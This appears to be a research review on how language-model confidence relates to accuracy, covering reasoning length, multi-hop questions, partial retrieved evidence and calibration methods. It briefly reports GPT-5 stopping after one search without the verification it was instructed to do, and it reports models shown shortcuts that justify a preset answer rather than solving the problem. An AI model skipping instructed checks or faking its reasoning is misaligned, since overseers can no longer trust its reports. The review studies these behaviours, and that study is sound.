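Between no reasoning and the most reasoning, confidence rose by three points and accuracy by 28 points. Overconfidence therefore halved, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. The paper's case for drift relies on calibration errors of 4.4, 10.4, 5.0 and 1.5 points for the four rows. Those figures can't be right, because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. The experiment is also very small, and only 574 of its 1,368 replies (including some from a larger model) were usable.

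Probability theory also implies that commitment can't raise a given answer's average probability across chains of thought. In the earlier example, the first singer's spouse gets a probability of 99% in 60% of the chains and close to zero in the rest. That averages to about 59%, which is also how often the model gives that answer. The same holds for any answer, however long the reasoning is. Longer reasoning does raise the probability of whichever answer the model ends up giving. If the reasoning adds information, as when a model works through a calculation, accuracy rises too and the extra confidence is justified. Confidence is inflated only to the extent that it rises more than accuracy does.

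Longer reasoning tends to go with lower confidence. Welch and colleagues found this for every measure they tried. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports the same for stated confidence on two sets of graduate-level exam questions, with an especially large drop for DeepSeek-R1. In the smaller models, calibration got slightly worse once the reasoning passed 10,000 tokens. These are correlations, and models reason for longer about hard questions, so the low confidence may come from the difficulty. Testing the effect of extra reasoning requires giving a model the same questions with different amounts of reasoning.

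### Reasoning models with small and large budgets

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. On average, accuracy and calibration both improved with more reasoning, but the effect depended on the kind of question. This result is milder than the claim in their abstract that reasoning models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning.

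- **GPQA** (graduate-level science): accuracy rose by 10.8 points and calibration error fell by 5.5.
- **StrategyQA** (yes-or-no questions with hidden steps): neither changed much.
- **SimpleQA** (obscure single facts): accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose by much more.

They also measured calibration error on questions that a model got wrong at all three reasoning levels. It rose by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude between low and high reasoning. Since every answer to these questions was wrong, the increase means that the models became more confident in their wrong answers. If the extra reasoning had made confidence more informative, confidence on these questions should have fallen.

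A plausible explanation is that a model can work out a physics problem by reasoning for longer, but if it never learned an obscure date, it can only find more reasons to support a guess. A model can get a multi-hop question wrong because it has trouble combining two facts it knows, in which case more reasoning should raise accuracy and make high confidence more appropriate. It can also be missing one of the facts, such as who the singer was, and more reasoning may then just make it more confident in the wrong person. StrategyQA is the closest to a multi-hop test here, but it can't show whether this explanation is right because extra reasoning hardly changed accuracy on it.

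*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports a result that fits this explanation. When models judged how confident experts are in statements about climate and health, larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. Reasoning models chose the right confidence level for 48.7% of the statements, while a system that could search for evidence did so for 89.3%.

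Mei and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. All four models were generally overconfident, often giving confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. Across the five question sets, each model's calibration error tended to be higher where its accuracy was lower, with a correlation of −0.69 for Claude, near −1 for R1 and o3-mini, and −1 for Gemini. This would happen if confidence stayed about the same regardless of difficulty. It also suggests that LifeEval, on which R1 adjusted to difficulty almost perfectly, was close to a best case.

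### Asking a model to inspect its reasoning

If written steps can expose a weak link, it might help to have a model look for one. Mei and colleagues gave a model's question, reasoning and answer to a new session and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In one case a model had guessed that Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra in 1961, and was 75% confident. The reviewing session noticed that the reasoning relied on rough guesses about the artists' lives and gave 20%. (The correct year is 1969.)

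Asking the reviewer neutrally to assess the reasoning slightly increased the average calibration error, but asking it to identify flaws reduced the error on all three of the harder question sets. Also hiding the original confidence from the reviewer improved calibration on SimpleQA and GPQA but slightly worsened it on StrategyQA. Results differed by model too. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

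It's unclear how much of the improvement came from finding real flaws. Telling a reviewer to look for flaws probably lowers its confidence in everything, and that alone reduces the calibration error of an overconfident model. A larger drop in confidence on wrong answers than on right ones would suggest that the reviewer found real flaws, but Mei and colleagues measured calibration, not discrimination. On multi-hop questions, a wrong bridge entity can also appear in otherwise flawless reasoning, and a reviewer that has learned the same false fact won't catch the error.

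### What stated confidence measures

A model's stated confidence may track its willingness to stand by an answer more than whether the answer is correct, whether or not it reasons in writing. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again, along with any reasoning, and chose either to show the answer to a user or to reply "I don't know." "Commitment" here means willingness to stand by an answer, not settling early on a line of reasoning.

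Kumaran tested four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, on four sets of hard questions. Stated confidence predicted the later decision to answer or decline better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The median difference in AUROC was 0.16. Some difference is expected even if confidence tracks only correctness, because the confidence of a model that declines whenever it falls below a threshold will predict its decisions very well. To check whether this explained the result, Kumaran took the stated confidence of models that don't reason in writing and removed the part that their token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted decisions (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

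This result is a reason not to expect too much from written steps. They can make stated confidence more accurate only if the model uses them to judge whether the answer is right, not just whether it is willing to give it. The result doesn't show that reasoning inflates confidence, because the study didn't vary the amount of reasoning, and the difference was about as large in the models that answered without reasoning (0.13, statistically indistinguishable from 0.16).

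### Reading confidence before the reasoning ends

Kumaran's results also show that token probabilities become less informative when models reason. In models that answered without reasoning, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did (AUROCs of 0.62–0.80, against 0.53–0.65 for ratings on a verbal scale). In reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make.

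The doubt may remain, but the probabilities of the answer's tokens no longer reflect it. In the example with two possible singers, the model gives the singer's name a probability of about 60% when it writes it. The probability it then gives the spouse's name takes that choice of singer as given. After long reasoning, even the singer's name may look certain, because the model may have mentioned it several times before stating its conclusion. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured this loss step by step. The calibration error of token probabilities rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, and nearly all the readings fell within a narrow range.

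After a model writes out its reasoning, its probabilities may still indicate whether its answer is right. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that written reasoning concentrates probability on fewer tokens, but that probability remains more concentrated for right answers than for wrong ones. The tests had fixed answer options and covered algebra, sports and coin flips.

One remedy is to interrupt the reasoning and see what the model would answer at that point. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a fixed phrase that introduces an answer to the unfinished reasoning, lets the model complete the answer, and records the lowest probability of any token in it. It uses the lowest probability rather than the average because one doubtful digit can make a whole number wrong. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) uses a probe on the model's internal states to estimate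 the final answer throughout the reasoning, without interrupting it, then averages the uncertainty over the few positions where the estimate is most certain.

How confidence changes during reasoning can be more informative than its final value. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* tracks how uncertain the model is about its final answer after each step. The total drop in uncertainty was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. Whether uncertainty fell at every step was more useful. Answering only the 74% of questions that met this condition raised accuracy by 5.8 points. The method used about 1,500 tokens per question.

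High confidence early in the reasoning can be a sign that the model isn't actually solving the problem. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small Qwen models ways to get maths and coding problems right without solving them, such as hiding the answer in the question's number. When a model used one of these shortcuts, its confidence in the final answer was high from the start, and the written reasoning only justified that answer. When the model solved the problem properly, its confidence rose gradually. On maths problems with hidden answers, repeated sampling from the unfinished reasoning distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.92. A measure of how concentrated the next-token probabilities were did nearly as well (0.87) in about a tenth of the time. Asking the model for its confidence did worse than chance (0.41).

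Nobody seems to have measured how confidence changes during reasoning on multi-hop questions, where the mention of the bridge entity is a natural point to measure it. For example, a question might require the model to identify a singer, John Lennon, to find his wife, Yoko Ono. If the model is already confident in "Yoko Ono" before its reasoning mentions Lennon, it has either memorised a link from the question to the answer or combined the two facts internally. If its confidence jumps only after it names Lennon, the answer depends on that name being right, and the confidence measured just before the jump still includes the model's doubt about the singer.

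## What happens to confidence when evidence covers only some of the steps?

A model that can search may find a document for one hop of a question and nothing for the next. Its confidence should rise less than it would if documents covered every hop. Suppose a question has three hops, and the model would get each one right 80% of the time from memory. With no documents, it should be about 51% confident in its answer (0.8³, leaving aside failures to combine the facts). A document that settles one hop should raise this to 64%, and a document for another hop should raise it to 80%. If a document shows that the model had the wrong bridge entity, its confidence in its original answer should drop.

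Nobody seems to have compared stated confidence with accuracy as documents cover more of the steps in a question. Existing studies mostly infer confidence from when a model stops searching or how it words its answers. They suggest that some models treat partial evidence as if it were complete. There is only weak evidence for the claim that one correct fact can make a model more confident in a wrong answer.

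### Searching one hop at a time

The simplest retrieval system searches once, using the whole question. This often fails on multi-hop questions, because the page with the last fact may have little in common with the question. The earlier example was a question about the spouse of the actor who plays the film character Vision. The actor is Paul Bettany, but a page about his marriage may not mention Vision. Step-by-step retrieval looks up the actor first, then puts "Paul Bettany" into the next query.

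*HyperProve* (Nguyen Phu, Nguyen Quang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a question into sub-questions, writes each answer into the next sub-question, and starts each new search partly from the facts that supported the previous answer. The system got 71.6% of MuSiQue questions right, compared with 51.5% when the same language model used a single search.

A search can also seem to make progress through true, documented facts and still reach the wrong answer. In a four-hop example from Nguyen Phu and colleagues, an older system that kept matching facts against the original question failed to connect the Last Supper to Peter and instead followed a chain from Venice to the Republic of Venice.

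If a sub-question stays unanswered, HyperProve gives the language model the ten best documents and asks the original question again. It then returns an answer, though it could also decline. Unless the system reports that a sub-question went unanswered, the user can't tell this answer from one where every sub-question was resolved.

HyperProve plans its sub-questions in advance, but many systems let the model decide after each search whether to continue. Stopping is a behavioural sign of confidence, since it suggests that the model treats its evidence as sufficient, but it isn't a probability. A model may stop at 60% confidence because another search takes time, or continue at 95% because its instructions require it to verify everything.

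### Which models stop too soon?

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (January 2026) examines when 11 models answer and when they search again, using 1,186 chemistry questions of one to four hops. Each model had to search at least once before answering. After the first search, it could answer, or write an interim answer and search again, up to five searches in total.

The researchers called a run overconfident if it used fewer searches than the question had hops and its evidence was also thin. Evidence counted as thin in either of two cases:

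- Less than 80% of the hops had a key name or relation somewhere in the retrieved passages or the interim answers.
- The passages supported less than 60% of the sentences in the interim answers.

A run counted as underconfident if the model kept searching after it had enough evidence. The experiment included only questions that each model had got wrong without documents, to keep memory from hiding the effect.

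| Type of run | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overconfident (stopped too early) | 61.5% |
| Underconfident (searched too long) | 73.2% |
| Well calibrated (neither) | 74.2% |

Accuracy was about 13 points lower when runs stopped searching early, which counts as overconfidence, but almost unchanged when they searched too long. Part of the drop probably comes from the questions themselves, since the overconfident group contains only questions with two or more hops. A one-hop run can't count as overconfident because the compulsory search already matches its number of hops.

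GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, GLM 4.6 and Grok 4 Fast became overconfident more often as the number of hops grew, and GPT-5 changed the most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most stable, with little overconfidence at any number of hops. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often searched for too long.

The definition guarantees some of this growth in overconfidence. A model that always stopped after two searches with thin evidence would count as overconfident on every question with more than two hops and on no others. But such a model would be failing to respond to depth, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that the growth isn't inevitable.

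GPT-5 seems to have relied on its memory. The questions it answered after a single search were spread almost evenly across all four hop counts, and it got about 64% of them right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly answered after one search when questions had one or two hops, and about 79% of its single-search answers were right. GPT-5 also stopped after one search, with evidence missing, on 124 of the 390 multi-hop questions that it had answered correctly without documents. It had been instructed to verify its answers and did not, but its confidence in those answers may have been justified.

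Calling the model "overconfident" therefore goes beyond what the study measured. A model that stopped at 60% confidence because it judged another search not worthwhile would be well calibrated if it was right 61.5% of the time. To tell whether a model is overconfident or well calibrated, researchers need to ask it for a probability when it stops. Lin and colleagues did ask an agent for one at every step, and found it overconfident when its searches ran long, but they didn't record which hops its evidence covered.

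The chemistry results are more useful as a guide to what confidence *should* be when evidence is partial. This is the average accuracy across models, again on questions they had missed without documents:

| Share of interim sentences with support | Under 80% of hops covered | At least 80% covered |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40% | 30.6% | 66.7% |
| 40–60% | 50.6% | 78.1% |
| At least 60% | 66.5% | 85.9% |

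A model that stated 86% confidence whenever its sentences had good support would be about 19 points too confident when a hop was missing. Even with good coverage, 100% confidence would be too high. In 87% of the wrong answers, the passages the model had retrieved contained the correct answer, but the model failed to use it. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, so these percentages may be too low for newer ones.

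### Can one correct fact make a model more confidently wrong?

Lathkar (2026) argues in *Anchored Confabulation* that partial evidence can be worse than none. Lathkar proposes that one confirmed fact commits the model to a line of reasoning, and the model then fills in the remaining hops from memory, fluently but wrongly. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 160 three-hop questions from MuSiQue, with five retrieved passages per question. Lathkar then added the correct answer for each hop to the prompt, one at a time.

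Lathkar sorted the questions by whether GraphRAG, a system that follows links between entities in a database of facts, did better than plain retrieval. GraphRAG's answers overlapped more with the reference answers than plain retrieval's did on 99 questions, but not on the other 61. Lathkar estimated Sonnet's confidence from its wording, using the number of hedging phrases and the density of names. The score in this experiment is the AUROC for using that confidence to predict which questions were among the 99. A score above 0.5 means that Sonnet tended to sound more confident on questions where GraphRAG did better.

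The score was 0.613 with no facts supplied. It rose to 0.656 with one fact, then fell to 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three, which is close to chance. Lathkar concludes that the first fact increases confident errors and that missing facts are the root cause of these errors.

The score doesn't count errors, however. Graph retrieval can beat plain retrieval when both are wrong, and the other 61 questions include any that both systems missed. Lathkar also fixed the two groups using the run with no supplied facts. If the first fact let Sonnet answer some of the 99 questions correctly, and it then answered them more firmly, the score would rise even though Sonnet had improved. The drop at three facts is also weak evidence about causes, because the answer to the third hop is the answer to the whole question. (At four hops, where three facts don't include the final answer, the score also fell to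 chance, but on only 76 questions.)

The first rise is also small. With groups of 99 and 61, each score has a standard error of about 0.045, slightly more than the rise of 0.043. The comparison is somewhat more precise than these errors suggest because both runs use the same questions. But Lathkar's significance tests compare each score with chance, not with the previous score.

Results from the paper's own appendices also count against a general effect. Lathkar rescored the same answers with a fuller measure of confidence, which adds signs such as unusual length and phrases like "it's unclear", and repeated the experiment on two other models:

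| Facts supplied | Sonnet 4.6, hedges and names | Sonnet 4.6, fuller measure | Haiku 4.5, hedges and names | Haiku 4.5, fuller measure | Llama 3.1 8B, hedges and names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 | 0.616 | 0.570 | 0.614 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.589 | 0.526 | 0.662 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.492 | 0.626 | 0.565 | 0.598 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.551 | 0.533 | 0.461 | 0.583 |

The first fact raises the score in only two of the five columns. Sonnet's rise disappears under the fuller measure, and Haiku's appears only under that measure. This may be because a supplied fact gives the model another name to repeat, and the simpler measure counts names as a sign of confidence. The Haiku and Llama columns are also hard to interpret because Lathkar kept the groups from Sonnet's run, and those groups don't show which questions Haiku or Llama got wrong.

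Lathkar nevertheless proposes a law that the number of facts needed to trigger the effect is the number of hops divided by three, rounded down. This gives zero for two-hop questions and one for three-hop and four-hop questions. But at four hops the first fact lowered the score from 0.672 to 0.649, although Lathkar counts this as a weaker rise in the paper's main text. The law is therefore based on a rise at only one depth, and its prediction for six hops is untested.

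The paper also warns that step-by-step retrieval passes through the danger zone after its first search. Lathkar tested this with GPT-4o, and the score fell from 0.575 before the first extra search to 0.557 after it. This experiment does not support the warning, though Lathkar suggests that GPT-4o may be less prone to the effect than Sonnet.

One result does concern stated confidence. When GPT-4o was given one fact and rated its confidence from 1 to 5, its ratings scored 0.684, compared with 0.564 for its wording. So its ratings were higher where graph retrieval had done better, which is a bad sign if those answers were wrong. The result doesn't show that the first fact raised the ratings, because there are no such ratings at zero facts for comparison.

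A better experiment would give the model the facts one at a time, without the final answer, ask it to state the probability that its answer is correct, and check each new answer against the reference. The anchoring effect would raise the model's confidence more than its accuracy after the first fact.

The result would also depend on which measure of confidence the researchers chose. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked four measures through the same conversations with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. As the user kept talking, stated confidence fell even when accuracy was flat or rising. The probability of the answer's tokens often rose on the same turns, and P(True) barely moved in most conditions.

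Tran also tested whether evidence corrects errors that remained after one request to answer again. A retrieved sentence corrected 67–76% of them if it contained the answer and at most 16% if it didn't. Sentences without the answer also turned many correct answers into wrong ones. These were ordinary trivia questions, and a bridge fact could help more than a merely relevant sentence because it identifies what to look up next. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that evidence for an early hop will correct a mistake about a later one.

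### Right answers with missing evidence

A model can reach a correct final answer without evidence for every hop, but everything above counts that answer as a success. *StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 82 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, letting it search as it reasoned. An automatic checker then assessed each step, using a language model and a smaller model that judges whether one text supports another. It flagged a step if the evidence contradicted it, was about something else, or didn't establish it.

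| Final answer | Questions | At least one step flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 13 | 12 |
| Wrong | 69 | 56 |

The checker flagged a gap in the evidence for 12 of the 13 correct answers. Gaps were at least as common among correct answers as among wrong ones, so in this small sample the flags did not help distinguish the two.

When Ji and colleagues compared the checker with human labels for 181 steps, 71% of its flags were correct. If that rate held here and each question had one flag, eight or nine of the 12 gaps would be real. The rate could be lower for correct answers, since the checker raises false alarms on comparison questions, where the last step draws on several earlier ones. But the human labelers found gaps in 59% of all steps, so missing evidence was common even if some of the 12 gaps weren't real.

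The chemistry study found something similar in much stronger models. When the search had missed at least one hop completely, the models still got 49.2% of questions right, compared with 77.9% when it had missed none. The models had failed these questions without documents, so partial evidence must often have been enough for a good guess.

Researchers who judge confidence only by final answers will therefore reward a model for being confident in lucky guesses. The Qwen model answered 16% of the 82 questions correctly, but only one of those answers, about 1% of the questions, had no flagged gap. Confidence of 16% would be well calibrated for the claim "this answer is right" but far too high for "this answer is right and the documents support it". The first claim is enough for someone answering a quiz question, but a lawyer who has to cite the documents needs the second.

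Calibration may not carry over to new questions if a model fills gaps in the evidence from memory. If the model remembers Wikipedia well, high confidence despite a missing step will look well calibrated on a Wikipedia benchmark. The same confidence would be too high for questions about a company's private files, where memory can't fill the gap.

### A wrong answer that looks supported

One question in *StepGap* is where the designer of the Peter and Paul Fortress died. The search returns a sentence identifying the fortress as the original citadel of St Petersburg and Domenico Trezzini as its designer. A model that answers "St Petersburg" is right, but the sentence doesn't include where Trezzini died.

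If the question instead asks where the designer was *born*, the same search returns the same sentence, and the model again answers "St Petersburg". That is wrong, because Trezzini was born in Astano, in what is now Switzerland. The first hop is still correct and fully documented, but the sentence that names the designer also contains the wrong city.

Suppose the model was 70% sure from memory that Trezzini designed the fortress, and has a 40% chance of getting his birthplace right if he did. Before the search, it should be 28% confident in its answer. The search confirms that he designed it, so the model's confidence should rise to 40%. If the model treats the sentence it found as evidence for the whole answer and states 90%, it is 50 points too confident. A reader who checks the citation will still find the right fortress, the right designer and the city the model named.

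An automatic check could miss the problem too. Suppose the model's interim answer makes three statements: Trezzini designed the fortress, the fortress is in St Petersburg, and Trezzini was born there. The document supports two of the three, and 67% exceeds the chemistry study's 60% threshold. Trezzini's name also appears in the document, so the second hop could count as covered. By that study's rules, the model would have enough evidence to stop, even though it searched only once for a two-hop question and never looked up a birthplace.

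Asking the model to rate its evidence may not help either. Lathkar had Sonnet rate from 0 to 1 how well the retrieved passages supported answering each question. Passages that covered both ends of a chain but not the link between them could still get ratings of 0.7 to 0.9. A narrower request, such as quoting the sentence that gives Trezzini's birthplace, is harder to satisfy when the evidence is missing, because the passages contain no such sentence.

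## How can confidence be made to respond to the number of steps?

A single confidence rating for a whole answer can hide a weak step, as it could in the question about where Trezzini was born. Researchers have tried three remedies: scoring each step and combining the scores, training the model to state calibrated probabilities, and correcting its confidence after it has answered. Each has greatly reduced calibration error on average. However, only one of the experiments below measured calibration separately at one, two and three hops, and none clearly shows that a method developed on questions with few steps still works on questions with more.

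### Scoring each fact

Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, had models write out the facts behind an answer as triplets (subject, relation, object), each with its own confidence. One of their questions asks whether Quentin Tarantino or Akira Kurosawa won an Academy Award first. In their illustration, the triplet dating Tarantino's first award to 1994 gets 90% confidence, and the one dating Kurosawa's to 1980 gets 30%. The low confidence is appropriate because the reference date for Kurosawa is 1951, though the final answer, Kurosawa, is still correct.

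They tested this on 1,000 Japanese questions of two or three hops. A fact's confidence was either a number the model stated or the share of ten samples that contained the fact. For comparison, they also asked for one stated confidence in the whole chain of facts. These are the calibration errors:

| Confidence | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, whole chain | 0.295 | 0.285 | 0.516 |
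| Stated, each fact | 0.297 | 0.316 | 0.508 |
| Sampling agreement, each fact | 0.172 | 0.190 | 0.107 |

The improvement seems to come from sampling. Ishii and colleagues attribute it to the finer scoring, which splits the chain into facts, but the first two rows are almost the same. But when they rescaled each method's confidences with a single fitted number, the whole-chain rating had a lower error than sampling on two of the three models (0.064 against 0.139 for GPT-4.1-mini).

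Scores for separate facts are more useful for finding right answers that rest on wrong facts. To find these answers, Ishii and colleagues used the lowest confidence among the facts, which had an AUROC of 0.74, 0.69 and 0.84 on the three models. Agreement on the final answer had an AUROC of only 0.59, 0.53 and 0.65. Both measures came from sampling, so the comparison is fair here.

Ishii and colleagues also looked at 90 false facts that agreement had missed because they appeared in all ten samples. About half gave a slightly wrong number, such as 1873 for 1871, and 38% confused similar names or entities. Confusing two entities at the first hop gives a wrong bridge entity with full confidence. Their results pool two-hop and three-hop questions, so they don't show how the scores change as the number of hops increases.

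### Combining the scores

Once each fact has a confidence, a rule is needed to combine them into one number. Suppose a question asks where the husband of a song's singer was born, and the model is 90% confident of the singer, 80% of her husband and 60% of his birthplace. The product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43%. The minimum is 60%. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product, is 76%.

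Adding a fourth hop, such as the mayor of that town, with 90% confidence lowers the product to 39% and leaves the minimum at 60%, but raises the geometric mean to 79%. The geometric mean can't be right for chains, because confidence shouldn't rise when a question needs another uncertain fact. The minimum is the upper Fréchet bound, so it is accurate only if the other facts are right whenever the least certain one is.

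King and colleagues compared these rules on AI agents that had carried out office tasks or repaired software. A language model first splits the claim "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, each of them necessary and all of them together sufficient. It then attaches evidence from the agent's log to each claim, marking whether the evidence supports the claim, undermines it or leaves it unverified. A separate call scores each claim, and a rule combines the scores. Every rule below used the same claims and scores, from about 190 runs of each kind:

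| Rule | Singer example, three facts | Office tasks: calibration error | Office tasks: AUROC | Software repair: calibration error | Software repair: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 43% | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Lower Fréchet bound | 30% | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Minimum | 60% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Geometric mean | 76% | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Maximum | 90% | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

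The product was the best calibrated of these rules on both kinds of task, but the minimum and the geometric mean were slightly better at ranking the office runs.

Most of the benefit came from doing the arithmetic outside the model. When King and colleagues suggested in the prompt that the model reason in terms of smaller claims, and then asked for one number, the calibration error was 0.38. Showing the model the finished set of claims with their evidence reduced the error only to 0.35, while scoring the claims separately and multiplying the scores reduced it to 0.10. So a model can be given every part of the problem and still not lower its confidence enough.

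The product may be well calibrated only because two errors cancel. Overconfidence in each claim makes the product too high, and claims that tend to succeed or fail together make it too low. How well these errors cancel can depend on which model does the scoring. With Qwen 3.8 27B, the average confidence on the main set of office tasks was 39%, the same as the success rate. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 15%, 24 points below the success rate.

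Unnecessary claims also lower the product without making failure more likely. Three language models checked a sample of Qwen's claims for office tasks and judged only 42–64% of them necessary. A single bad score can also make the whole estimate far too low. One agent tried a forbidden status value, then corrected it after it was rejected. The evidence included the first attempt but not the correction, so one claim got 10% and the whole task got 8%, although the agent had succeeded.

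The product rule can also give too low or too high a confidence on multi-hop questions. It gives the Kurosawa answer 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%, which is far too low because almost any plausible date for his first award is earlier than 1994. When the model answers immediately, the rule can give too high a confidence unless it includes the factor that accounts for failures to combine known facts.

King and colleagues didn't test multi-hop questions or report calibration by the number of claims. The product falls automatically with each added claim, so it needs no training on long chains, but it is unknown whether it falls by the right amount on them.

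### Telling the answering model how good its evidence is

The scores can also go to the model that writes the answer, which then sets the final confidence itself. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Calibration*, trained a small model to pick a path through a database of facts and to estimate how reliable the path is. Its training target was:

path confidence = (0.5 + correct answers returned) / (1 + all answers returned)

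For a question about the name of Snoopy's brother, following the "sibling" link returns Spike and Belle. Only Spike is correct, so the path scores (1 + 0.5) / (2 + 1), or 50%. Adding the condition "male" leaves only Spike and raises the score to (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 1), or 75%. The added 0.5 and 1 keep a path with one result from scoring exactly 0 or 100%. A larger model, GPT-3.5 in the main tests, then receives the paths with their scores and gives a confidence with each of its answers.

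Lu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 film questions at each depth. F1 in this table measures how closely the model's list of answers matched the reference list:

| Hops | F1 without path scores | F1 with them | Calibration error without path scores | Calibration error with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 95.1% | 0.164 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 97.9% | 0.437 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 85.4% | 0.572 | 0.059 |

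Calibration with path scores was good at all three depths, which no other experiment in this section shows.

But the method probably worked by correcting underconfidence, rather than overconfidence as Lu and colleagues say. At two hops, nearly all the answers were right even without path scores, so the model had almost no room to be overconfident. An error of 44 points must have come mostly from confidence that was too low. Many of these questions have several right answers, and GPT-3.5 may have divided its confidence among them. The scores may have helped by giving it evidence that every answer on the path was likely to be right. This is a real improvement, but it differs from making an overconfident model more cautious about long chains.

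The film questions also had a separate training set for each depth, so the result gives no evidence about deeper questions. The error was still about 0.18 on a harder set with questions of up to four hops, and about 0.045 on another set with at most two.

The path scores depend on the accuracy of the answer key. For "Where did George W. Bush live as a child?", the key lists only New Haven, where he was born, although he grew up largely in Midland, Texas. Lu and colleagues present a rival system's correct answer, Midland with 100% confidence, as an overconfident error.

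### Training a model to state honest probabilities

Training can change the model's own confidence, so that no extra machinery is needed when it answers. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The model reasons, answers, and states a probability p of being right. Its reward is:

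- 2p − p² if the answer is right
- −p² if the answer is wrong

Under Guo and colleagues' rule, the model earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is q and the stated confidence is p, the average reward is q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p², which simplifies to 2qp − p² and is highest when p = q. That maximum is q², so the model also gains by getting more answers right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 90% earns 0.27, and stating 100% earns 0.20. A simpler reward of p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one would fail, because the model would do best by stating 100% whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

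Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) uses the same rule in another form. It gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer therefore scores 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p².

Guo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model this way and tested it on 500 questions from each of five sets. TriviaQA and Natural Questions mostly ask for single facts. The last column follows from their figures for accuracy and for confidence on right and wrong answers:

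| Question set | Confidence on wrong answers, before → after | Calibration error, before → after | Accuracy after | Mean confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.866 → 0.329 | 0.242 → 0.211 | 68% | 48% |
| Natural Questions | 0.888 → 0.426 | 0.367 → 0.033 | 48% | 50% |
| HotpotQA | 0.854 → 0.293 | 0.459 → 0.085 | 36% | 38% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.823 → 0.343 | 0.407 → 0.164 | 28% | 44% |
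| MuSiQue | 0.809 → 0.207 | 0.543 → 0.089 | 14% | 23% |

The model became far less sure of its wrong answers, and its accuracy held steady or improved. The starting errors were probably larger than the table shows. Before training, the model's average confidence across the five sets was about 87% and its accuracy 35%, so its overall calibration error must have been at least 0.5. For 2WikiMultihopQA, the paper also reports a drop from 0.357 to 0.036 and another from 0.647 to 0.133, and the second fits the model's high starting confidence best.

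The trained model was much better calibrated on average than on the individual datasets. Its calibration error on a mixed test was only 0.049, but it was 21 points underconfident on TriviaQA, 16 points overconfident on 2WikiMultihopQA and 9 points overconfident on MuSiQue. From TriviaQA to MuSiQue, accuracy fell by 54 points and confidence by only 24, so the model still showed the hard-easy effect despite being trained specifically to be calibrated. However, the datasets differ in more than their number of hops, and Guo and colleagues don't report results by hop.

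In theory the reward should prevent this, because the model scores best on every question, whatever its depth, by stating its true chance of being correct. In practice the model can respond only to differences it has learned to detect. If it can't tell two-hop questions from four-hop ones, the best it can do is state its average accuracy across both. The reward also applies only to questions in the training data, so it doesn't directly train the model to state accurate confidence on questions deeper than those.

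Some of the remaining errors start with one false fact in a chain of reasoning. When asked whether two films came from the same country, the trained model placed one in France and the other in Belgium, and answered "No" with 90% confidence, although both are French. Each later step followed from the false fact, so nothing in the reasoning gave the model a reason to be less confident.

Guo and colleagues also trained a version that can flag doubt during its reasoning by writing a special marker. A right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer loses 2 points without the marker and earns 0 with it. If the chance of being right is q, using the marker gives a higher expected score when 3.5q is more than 5q − 2(1 − q), which is when q is below about 57%.

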